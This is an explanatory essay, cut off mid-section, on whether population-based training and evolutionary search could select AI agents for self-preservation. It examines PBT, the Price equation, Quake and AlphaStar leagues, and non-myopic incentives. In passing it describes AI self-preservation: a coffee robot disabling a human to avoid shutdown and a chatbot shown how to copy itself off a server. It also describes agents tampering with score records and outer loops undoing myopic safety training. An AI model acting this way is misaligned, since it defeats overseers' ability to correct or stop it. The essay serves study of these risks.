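# Whether Population-Based Training and Evolutionary Search Reintroduce Fitness Selection

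## Why might selection among AI agents produce self-interest when gradient descent does not?

Population-based training and evolutionary search train AI systems by running many agents side by side, discarding the weaker ones and copying the stronger ones. An agent here is a model, usually a neural network, that takes actions and receives a score for them. Most AI training instead uses gradient descent, which adjusts a single model in small steps without discarding or copying any.

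The difference between selection and gradient descent matters to a long-running dispute about whether AI systems might come to value their own survival. Animals eat, flee and fight to stay alive because natural selection removed the lineages that did not. Several writers on AI infer that a system without such a history has no reason to care whether it continues to exist. Training methods that breed populations of agents weaken this inference because they reintroduce at least some of that selection.

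### How gradient descent trains a model

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer needs some measure of how well it does on the data at hand: a training score or, equally, an error that falls as the score rises. Gradient descent works out how steeply the error would change if each weight rose a little. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Written out,

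w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old),

where w is the list of weights, L the error, ∇L the list of slopes, and η a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn most of what they know by predicting the next words in human writing. According to Heylighen (2026) in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, this training strengthens the connections that led to a good prediction and weakens the others.

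Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to act. The model attempts a task, something grades the attempt, and the grade (the reward) determines how the weights change. Each bounded attempt is called an episode. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use the example of a coding agent whose reward in each episode is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model. Training makes the choices that preceded a high reward more likely, and this reward does not depend on whether the agent still exists after the episode.

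### What natural selection requires

The usual summary of evolution by natural selection goes back to Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). In slightly simplified form it has three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in some trait (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents in that trait (heredity).
3. Individuals with some versions of the trait leave more offspring than individuals with others (differences in reproduction, or in fitness).

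Lewontin's own wording of the heredity condition was stricter, requiring fitness itself to be heritable, so that prolific parents have prolific offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses an example to show that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height doesn't affect reproduction from then on. Evolution needs a heritable trait on which reproduction depends.

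The conditions for selection don't require genes, bodies or even life. One of Lewontin's examples is a test-tube experiment by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed RNA molecules with their chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced variants, some of which copied faster. In the presence of a substance that slows RNA copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of resistant to ordinary molecules grows more than a thousandfold in about 40 minutes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

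Godfrey-Smith notes that variation need not be random, so a population of AI agents can evolve even if its members differ because each has learned something different. But evolution also requires reproduction. If disease removes the weaker members of a population and nobody reproduces, he counts that as only part of the process. By the same standard, a developer who trains ten models and deletes nine has not yet evolved the population, because nothing has made new models from the survivor.

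Why did this process leave organisms with drives toward survival in particular? A standard equation for populations with mixed ages, which Godfrey-Smith uses for a different purpose, makes the reason visible:

1 = Σ λ^(−x) l(x) m(x).

Here l(x) is the chance that an individual of a given type survives to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring it has at that age, λ is the factor by which the type multiplies per unit of time, and the sum runs over all ages. Survival and fertility enter only as a product, so an animal that dies before breeding adds nothing, however fertile it would have been. Heritable traits that keep an animal alive until it breeds therefore tend to spread. The equation gives no weight to survival after the last offspring, though it ignores any help the animal gives its relatives.

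Heylighen borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors", inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection and act before it does, so an animal doesn't have to calculate its own fitness. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Pain, hunger and fear work similarly. Here, "evolved self-interest" means a disposition of this kind, a tendency toward one's own continuation or copying that spread because individuals with it survived and multiplied more than the rest.

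### The case that ordinary training lacks survival selection

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made an early and much-discussed argument that intelligence need not come with a drive to survive in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They argued that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, that helps an animal get what it wants but does not create those wants. In primates, intelligence and those wants evolved together, which they said is why people expect a clever machine to seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view these systems never needed a survival instinct, and "intelligence and survival are decoupled". Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers who restate this position in *The Selfish Machine*, point out an odd consequence,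 which is that humans might have reason to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy but not one they built themselves.

The 2019 essay does not go into how training works, so the following account fills in its argument. Gradient descent changes one set of weights, so there is no population in which some versions of the model could out-reproduce others. Each version has exactly one successor, whatever it did. The size and direction of each step depend only on the error on the current data. If a tendency would help the model stay in existence but has no effect on its score, the slope of the error with respect to that tendency is zero, and training does not push the model toward it. If the tendency lowers the model's score, training works against it.

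As an exception, an agent that plays a video game may well learn to avoid being killed, because death ends the episode and stops further reward. But it learns to protect a character inside a task, and the agent's weights carry on to the next episode whether or not that character dies.

Heylighen's August 2026 paper makes the case on broader grounds. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and its values grew out of that need. An AI system produces answers for other people, and if the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen accepts that AI is still subject to selection. Users and markets keep the technologies that serve them and drop the others, and he describes reinforcement learning itself, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, as a faster kind of trial and error in which successful responses survive. But he argues that the criterion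 is usefulness, which should produce systems that please their users, if anything too slavishly.

In their 2019 essay, Zador and LeCun base their argument on the absence of selection, while Heylighen bases his on what agents are selected for. A training method that copies some agents and discards others removes the essay's premise, but it does not affect Heylighen's argument as long as usefulness determines which agents get copied.

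Ordinary training by gradient descent also involves competition, though between parts of one model rather than between whole models. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that reinforcement learning selects among "cognitive patterns", meaning computations within a single network that influence what it does. If grabbing litter earns reward, training strengthens whatever circuit leads to litter-grabbing, and that circuit gains influence at the expense of others.

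Biologists have long had to distinguish between levels of selection. Lewontin describes a mutant in the fungus *Aspergillus* whose abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones within a cell, but a fungus left with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among organisms opposes it. Likewise, a circuit that gains influence within a network does not thereby make the network more likely to persist.

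### What copying whole agents would change

The question of whether training selects for self-interest arises again when training discards and copies entire agents. In population-based training, for instance, the program periodically overwrites weak models with copies of strong ones. The agents differ, a copy inherits the weights of its original, and performance decides which agents the program copies, so all three conditions for natural selection appear to hold. An agent and the chain of copies descended from it form a lineage, which can grow or die out.

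The conclusion that selection among AI agents will produce agents that want to live depends on three separate claims: that selection occurs, that it favours survival as such, and that the agent comes to want survival.

The easiest claim to establish is that selection occurs, but it implies very little about minds. Spiegelman's RNA molecules met all the conditions for selection, and no one thinks they had desires.

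Selection always favours whatever leads to copying, so in one sense it trivially favours survival. It is harder to say whether selection favours traits that keep an agent in the population, or multiply it, by means other than doing the task well. For example, an agent might tamper with the record of its score or sabotage its rivals' work. Such a trait can spread only where those means are available, which depends heavily on who or what decides which agents reproduce.

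In artificial selection a breeder chooses the criterion, whereas in natural selection the only test is whether an organism reproduces. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, observes that nearly all experiments in which robots "evolve" use artificial selection, and he suggests calling them robot husbandry. In one of his examples, researchers built swimming robots with tails of varying stiffness to study how backbones evolved in early fish. They scored each robot on how quickly it reached a light, how tightly it circled the light, how fast it swam and how little it wobbled, and used the scores to breed the next generation.

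Godfrey-Smith holds that biology does not need a sharp division between natural and artificial selection in its theory, and notes that preference and choice play a causal role in many cases that people call natural. The two views are compatible. Artificial selection is real selection, so calling a process artificial does not rule out evolution. It differs in its criterion, and therefore in the traits it favors. The argument that human breeders will domesticate AI systems rather than make them selfish therefore depends on how well the breeders' score measures what they care about.

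Even if selection favoured survival in some population of agents, the agents might not want to survive, because selection acts on behaviour and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris make this point about ordinary reinforcement learning, using a deliberately simplified model of how training shapes a coding agent. In their model, three kinds of agent are equally fit. One cares about reward itself. Another has some distant aim, such as a world with more paperclips, and does well in training to keep its influence for later. A third follows a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn a high score. Their training records would look alike, but they might behave quite differently once released. The same difficulty arises in a population of agents, where a habit that happens to keep a lineage going may involve no idea of the future at all.

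### Evolved and instrumental self-preservation

An agent could also protect itself without having been selected to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection with LeCun and Zador soon after the 2019 essay appeared, in a public exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the human. Let p be the chance of being switched off, and assume that the robot otherwise always succeeds. It delivers the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better policy for any p above zero, even though nobody built in a survival instinct. This self-preservation is instrumental, meaning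 that the agent adopts it as a means to some other goal. The claim that very many goals would lead a capable agent to adopt such means is called instrumental convergence.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in staying on ends when the coffee arrives, that designers would add safeguards to the objective, and that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. In the toy problem, this adds a penalty for pressing the button, so pressing it is worthwhile only if the penalty is smaller than p. Russell's calculation is correct for the problem as he set it up, and the replies concern how closely real systems will resemble that problem. LeCun's remark about the coffee points to a difference between instrumental and evolved self-preservation. The instrumental kind lasts as long as the goal it serves,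 so a developer who changes the goal may remove it, whereas an evolved drive needs no further goal and would be expected to persist when the task is done.

Heylighen also rejects the instrumental route to self-interest, arguing that an agent that tried to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would face an endless list, from termites to sunspots, that no computer could work through. This seems right about exhaustive planning, but it is less convincing for an agent that has to deal with a single obstacle that someone has just pointed out.

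In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that debate has centred on instrumental convergence. He argues that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures and works in software as well as in organisms, whereas the instrumental argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. The comparison is fair within limits. Evidence from biology shows that selection can produce selfishness under suitable conditions, but whether any method of training AI supplies those conditions is a separate question.

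People who discuss actual incidents often confuse self-preservation as a means to a goal with self-preservation produced by evolution. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it a company email saying that it would soon be shut down because the company had dropped that aim. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". But when the magazine asked him whether the model had a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals, which is the instrumental explanation rather than the evolutionary one. The chatbot's overriding goal and the description of how to escape the shutdown are enough to explain its behaviour without a history of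 selection among agents.

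## How does population-based training decide which agents are copied?

Population-based training (PBT) began as a tool for choosing hyperparameters, the settings of a training run that gradient descent does not itself adjust, such as the learning rate (the step size). Poor settings can ruin a run that takes weeks, and settings that work well at the start may work badly later. Developers usually trained many models side by side with different settings and kept the best, or trained models one after another and used each result to choose the next settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, combined the two approaches. Its program trains many models in parallel and, each time it copies a strong model over a weak one, varies the copy's settings.

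### The algorithm

Each agent in the population has weights θ and hyperparameters h, and it repeats the same four steps until training ends:

1. Train. The program updates the agent's weights by gradient descent many times, θ ← step(θ | h), using that agent's own hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate. The program measures the agent's performance, p = eval(θ). For agents that played games, this was the average reward over the last ten episodes.
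3. Exploit. Once the agent has trained for long enough since its last change, the program compares it with the rest of the population. If the agent is weak, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger agent.
4. Explore. The program alters the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each one by either 1.2 or 0.8 at random. It leaves the copied weights alone, and training continues from there.

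Training is the inner loop, and comparing, copying and altering agents is the outer loop, which runs much more slowly. In the game experiments, an agent took between one and ten million steps before the program checked whether to replace it.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules for the exploit step, all of which judge an agent by a single number, its score. Under truncation selection, the program ranks all agents by score, and each agent in the bottom 20% receives a copy of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%. Another rule compares an agent with one other, chosen at random, and copies the other only if its average score is higher and the difference passes a statistical test. The binary tournament is a simpler version without the test. Truncation selection worked slightly better than the binary tournament when the team trained networks to generate images.

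That number can differ from the one that gradient descent improves. In an experiment on English-to-German translation, the outer loop compared models by their BLEU score, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches one by a human. Gradient descent usually cannot improve BLEU directly because it needs a score whose slope it can calculate, while the outer loop only needs to compare the models' scores. The outer loop can therefore reward things that gradient descent does not, possibly including payoffs that arrive too late for gradient descent to take into account. A later experiment tested this possibility.

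### What a copy inherits

The exploit step supplies two of Lewontin's three conditions, heredity and differences in reproduction. The third, variation, comes from the agents' different starting weights and hyperparameters, the explore step, and what each agent learns from its own experience.

A copied agent starts with everything its original had learned, whereas a mouse that learns its way through a maze does not pass the route on to its young through its genes. Jaderberg and colleagues compare PBT to "Lamarckian" evolutionary algorithms, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life.

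"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" illustrates the advantage of copying with a toy problem. Two agents must each bring two numbers from 0.9 down to zero, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squares. One agent's training signal covers only the first number, and the other's covers only the second. If they train separately, each solves half the problem and scores about 0.4. If the weaker agent copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and then slightly changes the direction of its updates, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from the copying, because it let one agent start from the other's progress on one number and work on the remaining one.

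In reinforcement learning, an agent that finds a source of reward by chance also soon scores higher, and PBT then copies its weights to agents that never found it. With 40 agents on a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, PBT reached an average of 106% of human-level performance, compared with 93% from training the same number of agents on random settings and keeping the best. On four Atari games, PBT reached 181%, compared with 147%.

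Copying weights alone did not always help. In a smaller test with 20 agents on one maze task, full PBT scored 96.1, ordinary training 82.2, copying only the hyperparameters 81.5, and copying only the weights 74.2. On a memory task, copying only the weights did slightly better than full PBT.

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for two of their populations, one that generated images and one that played Atari games. In both, every agent alive at the end descended from the same initial agent. The exploit step can remove an original lineage but never create a new one, so the number of lineages can only fall. Several large families still survived for a long time before one took over.

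### A worked example with twenty agents

Suppose a simplified program trains 20 agents, ranks them after each stretch of training, and replaces the bottom four with one copy of each of the top four. One agent has discovered a trick that always puts any agent that has it above all those that don't. Further training neither removes the trick nor spreads it to other agents.

In the first round the program copies the one carrier, which makes two. The number doubles to four in the second round and eight in the third. Carriers now fill all four top places, but the program makes only four copies a round, so their number rises to 12, then 16, and reaches the whole population of 20 in the sixth round.

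In practice, truncation selection is less regular because it chooses which top agents to copy at random. With four draws from the top four, the program has a (3/4)^4, or about 32%, chance of missing the only carrier in the first round. A miss only delays copying, because an agent that always ranks first is never overwritten.

### Separating selection from training

Traits in a PBT population can change in two ways. The program copies some agents more than others, and gradient descent changes all of them between one copying and the next. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates these effects:

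Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, and z̄ is the population average. If z is 1 for agents with the trick and 0 for the rest, z̄ is the share of agents that have it. An agent's w is its number of successors in the next round, including itself if it stays. In the example, w is 2 for the top four agents, 1 for the middle twelve and 0 for the bottom four. The average, w̄, is 1 because the population stays at 20. Δz is the average difference in z between an agent and its successors by the time of the next ranking.

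The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures whether agents with more of the trait have more successors. This is the selection term. In the first round, the one carrier has two successors, so the average of w times z is 2/20. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives

Cov(w, z) = 2/20 − 1 × 1/20 = 0.05,

and the trait's share rises by five percentage points, from 5% to 10%. The covariance is 0.10 in the second round and 0.20 in each of the remaining four.

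The other part of the equation, E(w Δz)/w̄, is the transmission term. It averages the changes between agents and their successors, giving more weight to agents with more successors. In PBT, it measures the changes gradient descent makes between rounds of copying. The example assumed that training doesn't affect the trick, so the term was zero. Suppose instead that after the first round gradient descent removes the trick from one of the two carriers. The transmission term is then −0.05, which cancels the effect of copying and leaves the trait at 5%. If gradient descent produced the trick in other agents, the term would be positive, and the trick could spread even without copying.

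A single model trained by gradient descent always has exactly one successor, so the selection term is zero and all change appears as transmission. The equation is an identity that holds for any population, and it can also describe other levels. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to both learning algorithms and natural selection. But because it is an identity, it cannot predict how large either term will be. In PBT, agents may train on millions of steps of experience between copyings, which gives gradient descent a long time to strengthen or undo whatever the outer loop has spread.

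### Survival traits that do not affect the score

Suppose that one of the 20 agents has a disposition to resist deletion, but its task never gives it an opportunity to do so. The disposition doesn't affect the agent's score, which alone determines which agents the program copies. If agents with the disposition are no more skilled than the others on average, the expected covariance between the disposition and the number of copies is zero, so copying is not expected to make the disposition more common. Gradient descent does not favour it either, for the same reason as in a single model.

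A trait with an expected gain of zero can still spread to the whole population by chance. If all 20 agents are equally good and random noise decides the rankings, each has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming the ancestor of the entire population. If the trait starts in one agent and training leaves it in place, it ends up in every agent in 5% of runs and disappears in the other 95%, so its average share stays at 5%. Biologists call such chance change drift, and it can be strong in populations as small as those in PBT.

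The disposition can also spread because the program copies whole agents. If the agent that found the winning trick in the earlier example also happens to resist deletion, both traits reach all 20 agents in six rounds. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Sexual reproduction tends to separate such traits by mixing genes from two parents. Standard PBT never mixes the weights of two agents, so only further training can separate the traits.

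Some variants of PBT partly mix agents. *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes an evolutionary version that swaps hyperparameters between agents at random, but each new agent still gets its weights unchanged from one parent. A disposition stored in those weights can therefore be copied along with the traits that made the parent successful, as easily as in standard PBT.

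Hitchhiking can spread indifference to deletion as readily as self-preservation, depending on which the agent with the winning trick happens to have. Selection systematically favors self-preservation only if that disposition is linked to the score. For example, a general habit of removing obstacles might make an agent better at its task and also make it resist being switched off. Resistance would then covary positively with copying, even though resisting never helped any agent get copied. Whether skill and self-preservation are connected in this way depends on the agents and their tasks, so the copying rule alone doesn't determine it.

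### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

The outer loop can also change what the agents learn to pursue. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flags back to their own bases, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" opponents, which sends them back to their own base after a delay.

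Winning was a poor reward for gradient-based training because it gave an agent one piece of information after 4,500 actions. Agents that received only this reward learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave every agent its own table of internal rewards, with one entry for each of 13 kinds of game event, such as capturing a flag. The inner loop trained the agent to maximise

E[Σ γ^t R(ρ_t)],

where ρ_t is the event at time t, R(ρ_t) is the value that the agent's table gives it, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The outer loop compared agents by something else, namely the probability that their team would win.

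The program periodically paired two agents and estimated which would win if each filled an entire team. It based the estimate on ratings from ordinary training matches and used a 70% threshold to decide whether to copy. When it copied, it replaced the predicted loser's weights, hyperparameters and table of internal rewards with the winner's. It changed an inherited value by 20% up or down with a probability of 5%, then let the agent play a thousand games before it could change again.

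In this way the population evolved its own rewards. Early in training, agents received a high reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other side capture a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often towards the end of training, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

In a tournament with 40 human participants, the agents won more often than strong human players. On maps new to both sides, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Two professional game testers won only 25% of their games after twelve hours of practice, although they had learned to win consistently on a single fixed map by studying the agents' preferred routes. Agents that trained with hand-designed rewards against copies of themselves plateaued at a lower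 level of play. Evolved rewards do not account for all of that difference, because the full system also had a varied population of opponents and a network that worked on two timescales.

These internal rewards resemble hunger and pain, which Heylighen described as inner stand-ins for natural selection. The program selected agents for winning, and the agents learned from rewards that served as proxies for it. If an outer loop can shape rewards for tagging and defence, it could in principle shape a reward for staying in the population.

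In this experiment, the outer loop could change how much an agent valued a captured flag, but it could not add a reward for being copied or a penalty for being overwritten, because the researchers had fixed the list of 13 events in advance and all of them happened inside the game. Even if it could have, the agents could influence the copying program only through their results. The Quake agents show that selection among agents can produce useful internal motives, and these motives concerned winning at Capture the Flag.

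### What AlphaStar's league copied, froze and reset

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, also trained a population of agents, but it is a much weaker example of selection. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes a league of agents that first learned from recordings of human games and then played against one another. The program added new competitors by branching them from existing ones, whose weights it froze, so some agents had descendants. In PBT stronger agents produce more descendants, but the announcement gives no such rule for AlphaStar. For matches against humans, DeepMind chose agents from the mixture that was hardest to exploit.

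In October DeepMind (2019) announced a revised league, which started only from agents trained on human games and used none left over from earlier experiments. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe it in detail. It had twelve agents that kept learning for 44 days:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three alien races, trained to become the final players.
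- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played against everyone in the league, to find weaknesses that the others shared.

From time to time, the program saved a frozen copy of a learning agent and added it to the league as an opponent. Almost 900 of these copies accumulated. They did not learn any further and had no descendants.

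Exploiters could also be reset to the weights they had first learned from human games. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the program never reset the main agents, sometimes reset the league exploiters, and reset a main exploiter every time it added a copy of that exploiter to the league. It added the copy once the exploiter won often enough or had trained for a set number of steps. Winning could therefore cause a main exploiter to be reset, with what it had learned since the start kept only in a frozen copy. In PBT, the same wins would have led the program to copy the exploiter's weights over those of a weaker agent.

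Winning did affect how often a frozen player appeared in matches. When the program chose an opponent B for a learning agent A, it mostly made the choice of B more likely the lower A's chance of beating it. The usual weight was

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the probability that A beats B and p is a positive number that controls how strongly the program prefers difficult opponents. A frozen player that A always beat had a weight of zero and got no games against A. Players that were hard to beat therefore had more influence on what the others learned, but they did not multiply. By Lewontin's conditions, the revised league had variation and near-perfect copies but lacked the differences in reproduction that would have made strong lineages spread.

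In 2019, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. The exploiters contributed to this result. In a smaller test, adding them raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824. This is evidence for the value of varied opponents, but it is little evidence about what happens when a program makes new agents from the winners.

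### The cost of copying whoever is ahead

PBT copies the agents that are doing best when it compares them, which can be a mistake if other agents would have done better later. Jaderberg and colleagues called their method "greedy" for this reason. Populations of ten or fewer agents sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, while populations of 20 to 40 gave consistent improvements.

A larger population does not remove the problem when nearly every agent can improve its score now through a change that hurts it later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) shows this with the learning rate. A high rate is useful for much of training, but lowering it usually improves performance immediately. Agents that lower their rate early therefore win the next comparison, and PBT spreads their low rate through the population. It overwrites agents with higher rates,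 which might eventually have performed better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, image classifiers trained with the schedules PBT found averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

The same greediness limits what kinds of self-interest PBT could favour. If an agent gave up some of its current score to strengthen its lineage several comparisons later, the program would probably overwrite it before the benefit arrived. A sacrifice whose benefit arrives before the next comparison does not face this obstacle. The interval between comparisons, which the developer sets, therefore helps determine how late a benefit can arrive and still be selected for.

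Dalibard and Jaderberg developed FIRE PBT to select for longer-term performance. The method assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. It divides the population into groups. One group uses ordinary PBT, so its agents compete on current performance. Agents in another group compete on how well their weights would do if trained with the first group's settings.

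A separate worker, called an evaluator, copies the weights of an agent in the second group, trains them with the best settings from the first group, and records how quickly performance rises. The program compares the evaluator's network with its counterpart in the first group over stretches where the two have reached similar levels, so neither gains an advantage from starting higher. If the evaluator's network improves reliably faster, its weights replace the counterpart's. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 76.5%, almost the same as with the hand-tuned schedule.

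Liang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used PBT to evolve the loss function, the formula for the error that gradient descent tries to reduce. Formulas that made networks learn quickly at first often worked badly in the final stages of training. Their program therefore alternates between two ways of choosing which existing agents to keep. In some rounds it keeps the highest-scoring agents. In others it picks a larger group of high scorers, then keeps those that differ most in which test images they classify correctly. An agent can thus keep its place over a slightly higher-scoring one because it makes different mistakes.

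## Does copying the best agents reward behaviour that gradient descent ignores?

In simple simulations, copying the best agents can reward a sacrifice that gradient descent ignores because the benefit comes too late. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) trained agents in a way that should have made them indifferent to the future, then added population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop. With large populations, the agents often learned to give up reward in one step to get more in the next.

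An agent is myopic if it acts only for reward in the current step or episode, and non-myopic if it gives up some of that reward for later gain. The difference matters for self-interest because self-protection usually means giving up reward now for a later benefit. A myopic agent would have no reason to make sure that it still exists after the current episode.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news site whose recommender is scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender could raise its score by learning more about its readers, or by showing articles that drive away the less predictable ones, which would make its future task easier. The researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such a shift can be harmless or even desirable,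 as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

In the paper's terms, a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is revealed to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The recommender always has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, but it stays hidden if training depends only on the next click. An outer loop that compares recommenders after their audiences have changed might reveal the incentive, even if it uses the same score.

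Some safety proposals depend on keeping such incentives hidden. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of myopic training to stop agents from learning undesired multi-step plans that earn high reward. An outer loop around this kind of training might bring back some of the incentives that the training was meant to hide.

A learner can fail to act on an incentive revealed by its training because the task is too hard or the training too short, so a complicated experiment might miss the effect. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests simple enough that a learner would very likely act on any such incentive. A learner passes if it behaves myopically.

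### A prisoner's dilemma against the agent's last move

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent chooses at every step to cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current step, whatever the agent did in the previous one, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next step. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Over ten steps that follow a cooperative move, constant defection earns 1/2 once and −1/2 nine times, for a total of −4, against 0 for constant cooperation. The totals are equal after two steps, and cooperation is ahead from the third.

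The agent has a single weight, which sets its probability of defecting, and it does not observe its previous move. The inner loop uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Krueger and colleagues set the discount, γ, to zero, so each action gets credit only for the reward in the same step.

The effect on the agent's weight follows from the table. Let p be its probability of cooperating, and let c be 1 if it cooperated last time and 0 if it defected. Its expected reward in the current step is

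c − p/2 − 1/2.

By the time the agent acts, c is already fixed. Raising p therefore lowers the expected reward at a rate of 1/2, and gradient training moves the agent towards defection. Over many steps, however, an agent with a constant p also cooperated last time with probability p, so its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = −(1 − p)/2.

This rises with p at a rate of 1/2. The same change in weight hurts the agent in the current step but helps it in the long run. With a discount of zero, gradient training responds only to the immediate loss.

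### Why copying favours cooperation

Krueger and colleagues then added PBT with truncation selection to tune the learning rate. They scored each agent on its reward in the last step before the comparison, rather than on the sum of its rewards, which would have given the outer loop a longer time horizon.

Even a single reward is evidence of how an agent usually behaves, because it is higher by 1 if the agent cooperated the step before. Suppose one agent cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, so their expected scores are −0.05 and −0.45. When single rewards are compared, the more cooperative agent scores higher about 81% of the time and lower about 16%. The program will therefore usually copy the cooperative agent, even though defecting in that last step gives either agent a higher score than cooperating.

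If the trait is the probability of cooperating, copying makes the selection term of the Price equation positive and gradient training makes the transmission term negative, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. Without PBT, the agents learned to defect, which passes the test. With PBT and a large population, they often failed the test by cooperating more than they defected.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and several intervals between rounds of copying. Cooperation required a large enough population and a short interval. They expected both effects. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy. A short interval lets the outer loop act more often and leaves gradient training less time to undo what copying has spread.

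PBT may not have spread cooperation only by copying cooperative weights. It also copied learning rates, and an agent with a low learning rate would drift towards defection more slowly. Low rates might have spread because they kept agents cooperative for longer. The paper does not report the populations' final learning rates, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from slower training.

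### Copying after every step

PBT is greedy, but some populations cooperated even when the program compared and copied agents after every step, so that the reward for each cooperative move came one comparison too late.

Krueger and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an agent's moves are correlated over time. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it gives up reward on its current move while collecting the benefit of the previous one. If the agent has already been making such sacrifices, the program does not have to wait for the latest one to bring a benefit.

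The paper's appendix illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate and do no gradient training. One switches to defection and scores 1/2 while the others score 0, so the program copies it over a cooperator. In the next step the new copy scores 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector falls to −1/2. According to the appendix, the program then copies the new defector over the old one and the cycle repeats. But under the same rules the cycle ends, because both defectors then score −1/2, less than the remaining cooperators, and the program replaces them within a few more steps.

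With copying after every step, this simplified population can preserve cooperation but cannot acquire it from one agent's change of behaviour. If all five agents defect and one switches to cooperation, it scores −1 while the others score −1/2, so the program overwrites it before it can benefit. In the actual experiment, cooperation was present from the start because the agents began with random weights and, on average, cooperated about half the time.

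In the five-agent example, a copy receives the weights of the better agent but takes over the circumstances of the agent it replaces. A cooperator copied into a defector's place starts with a score of −1, because the last move there was a defection. The copy therefore inherits the disposition to cooperate but not the benefits of the original's past cooperation.

### A prediction test with the same conflict

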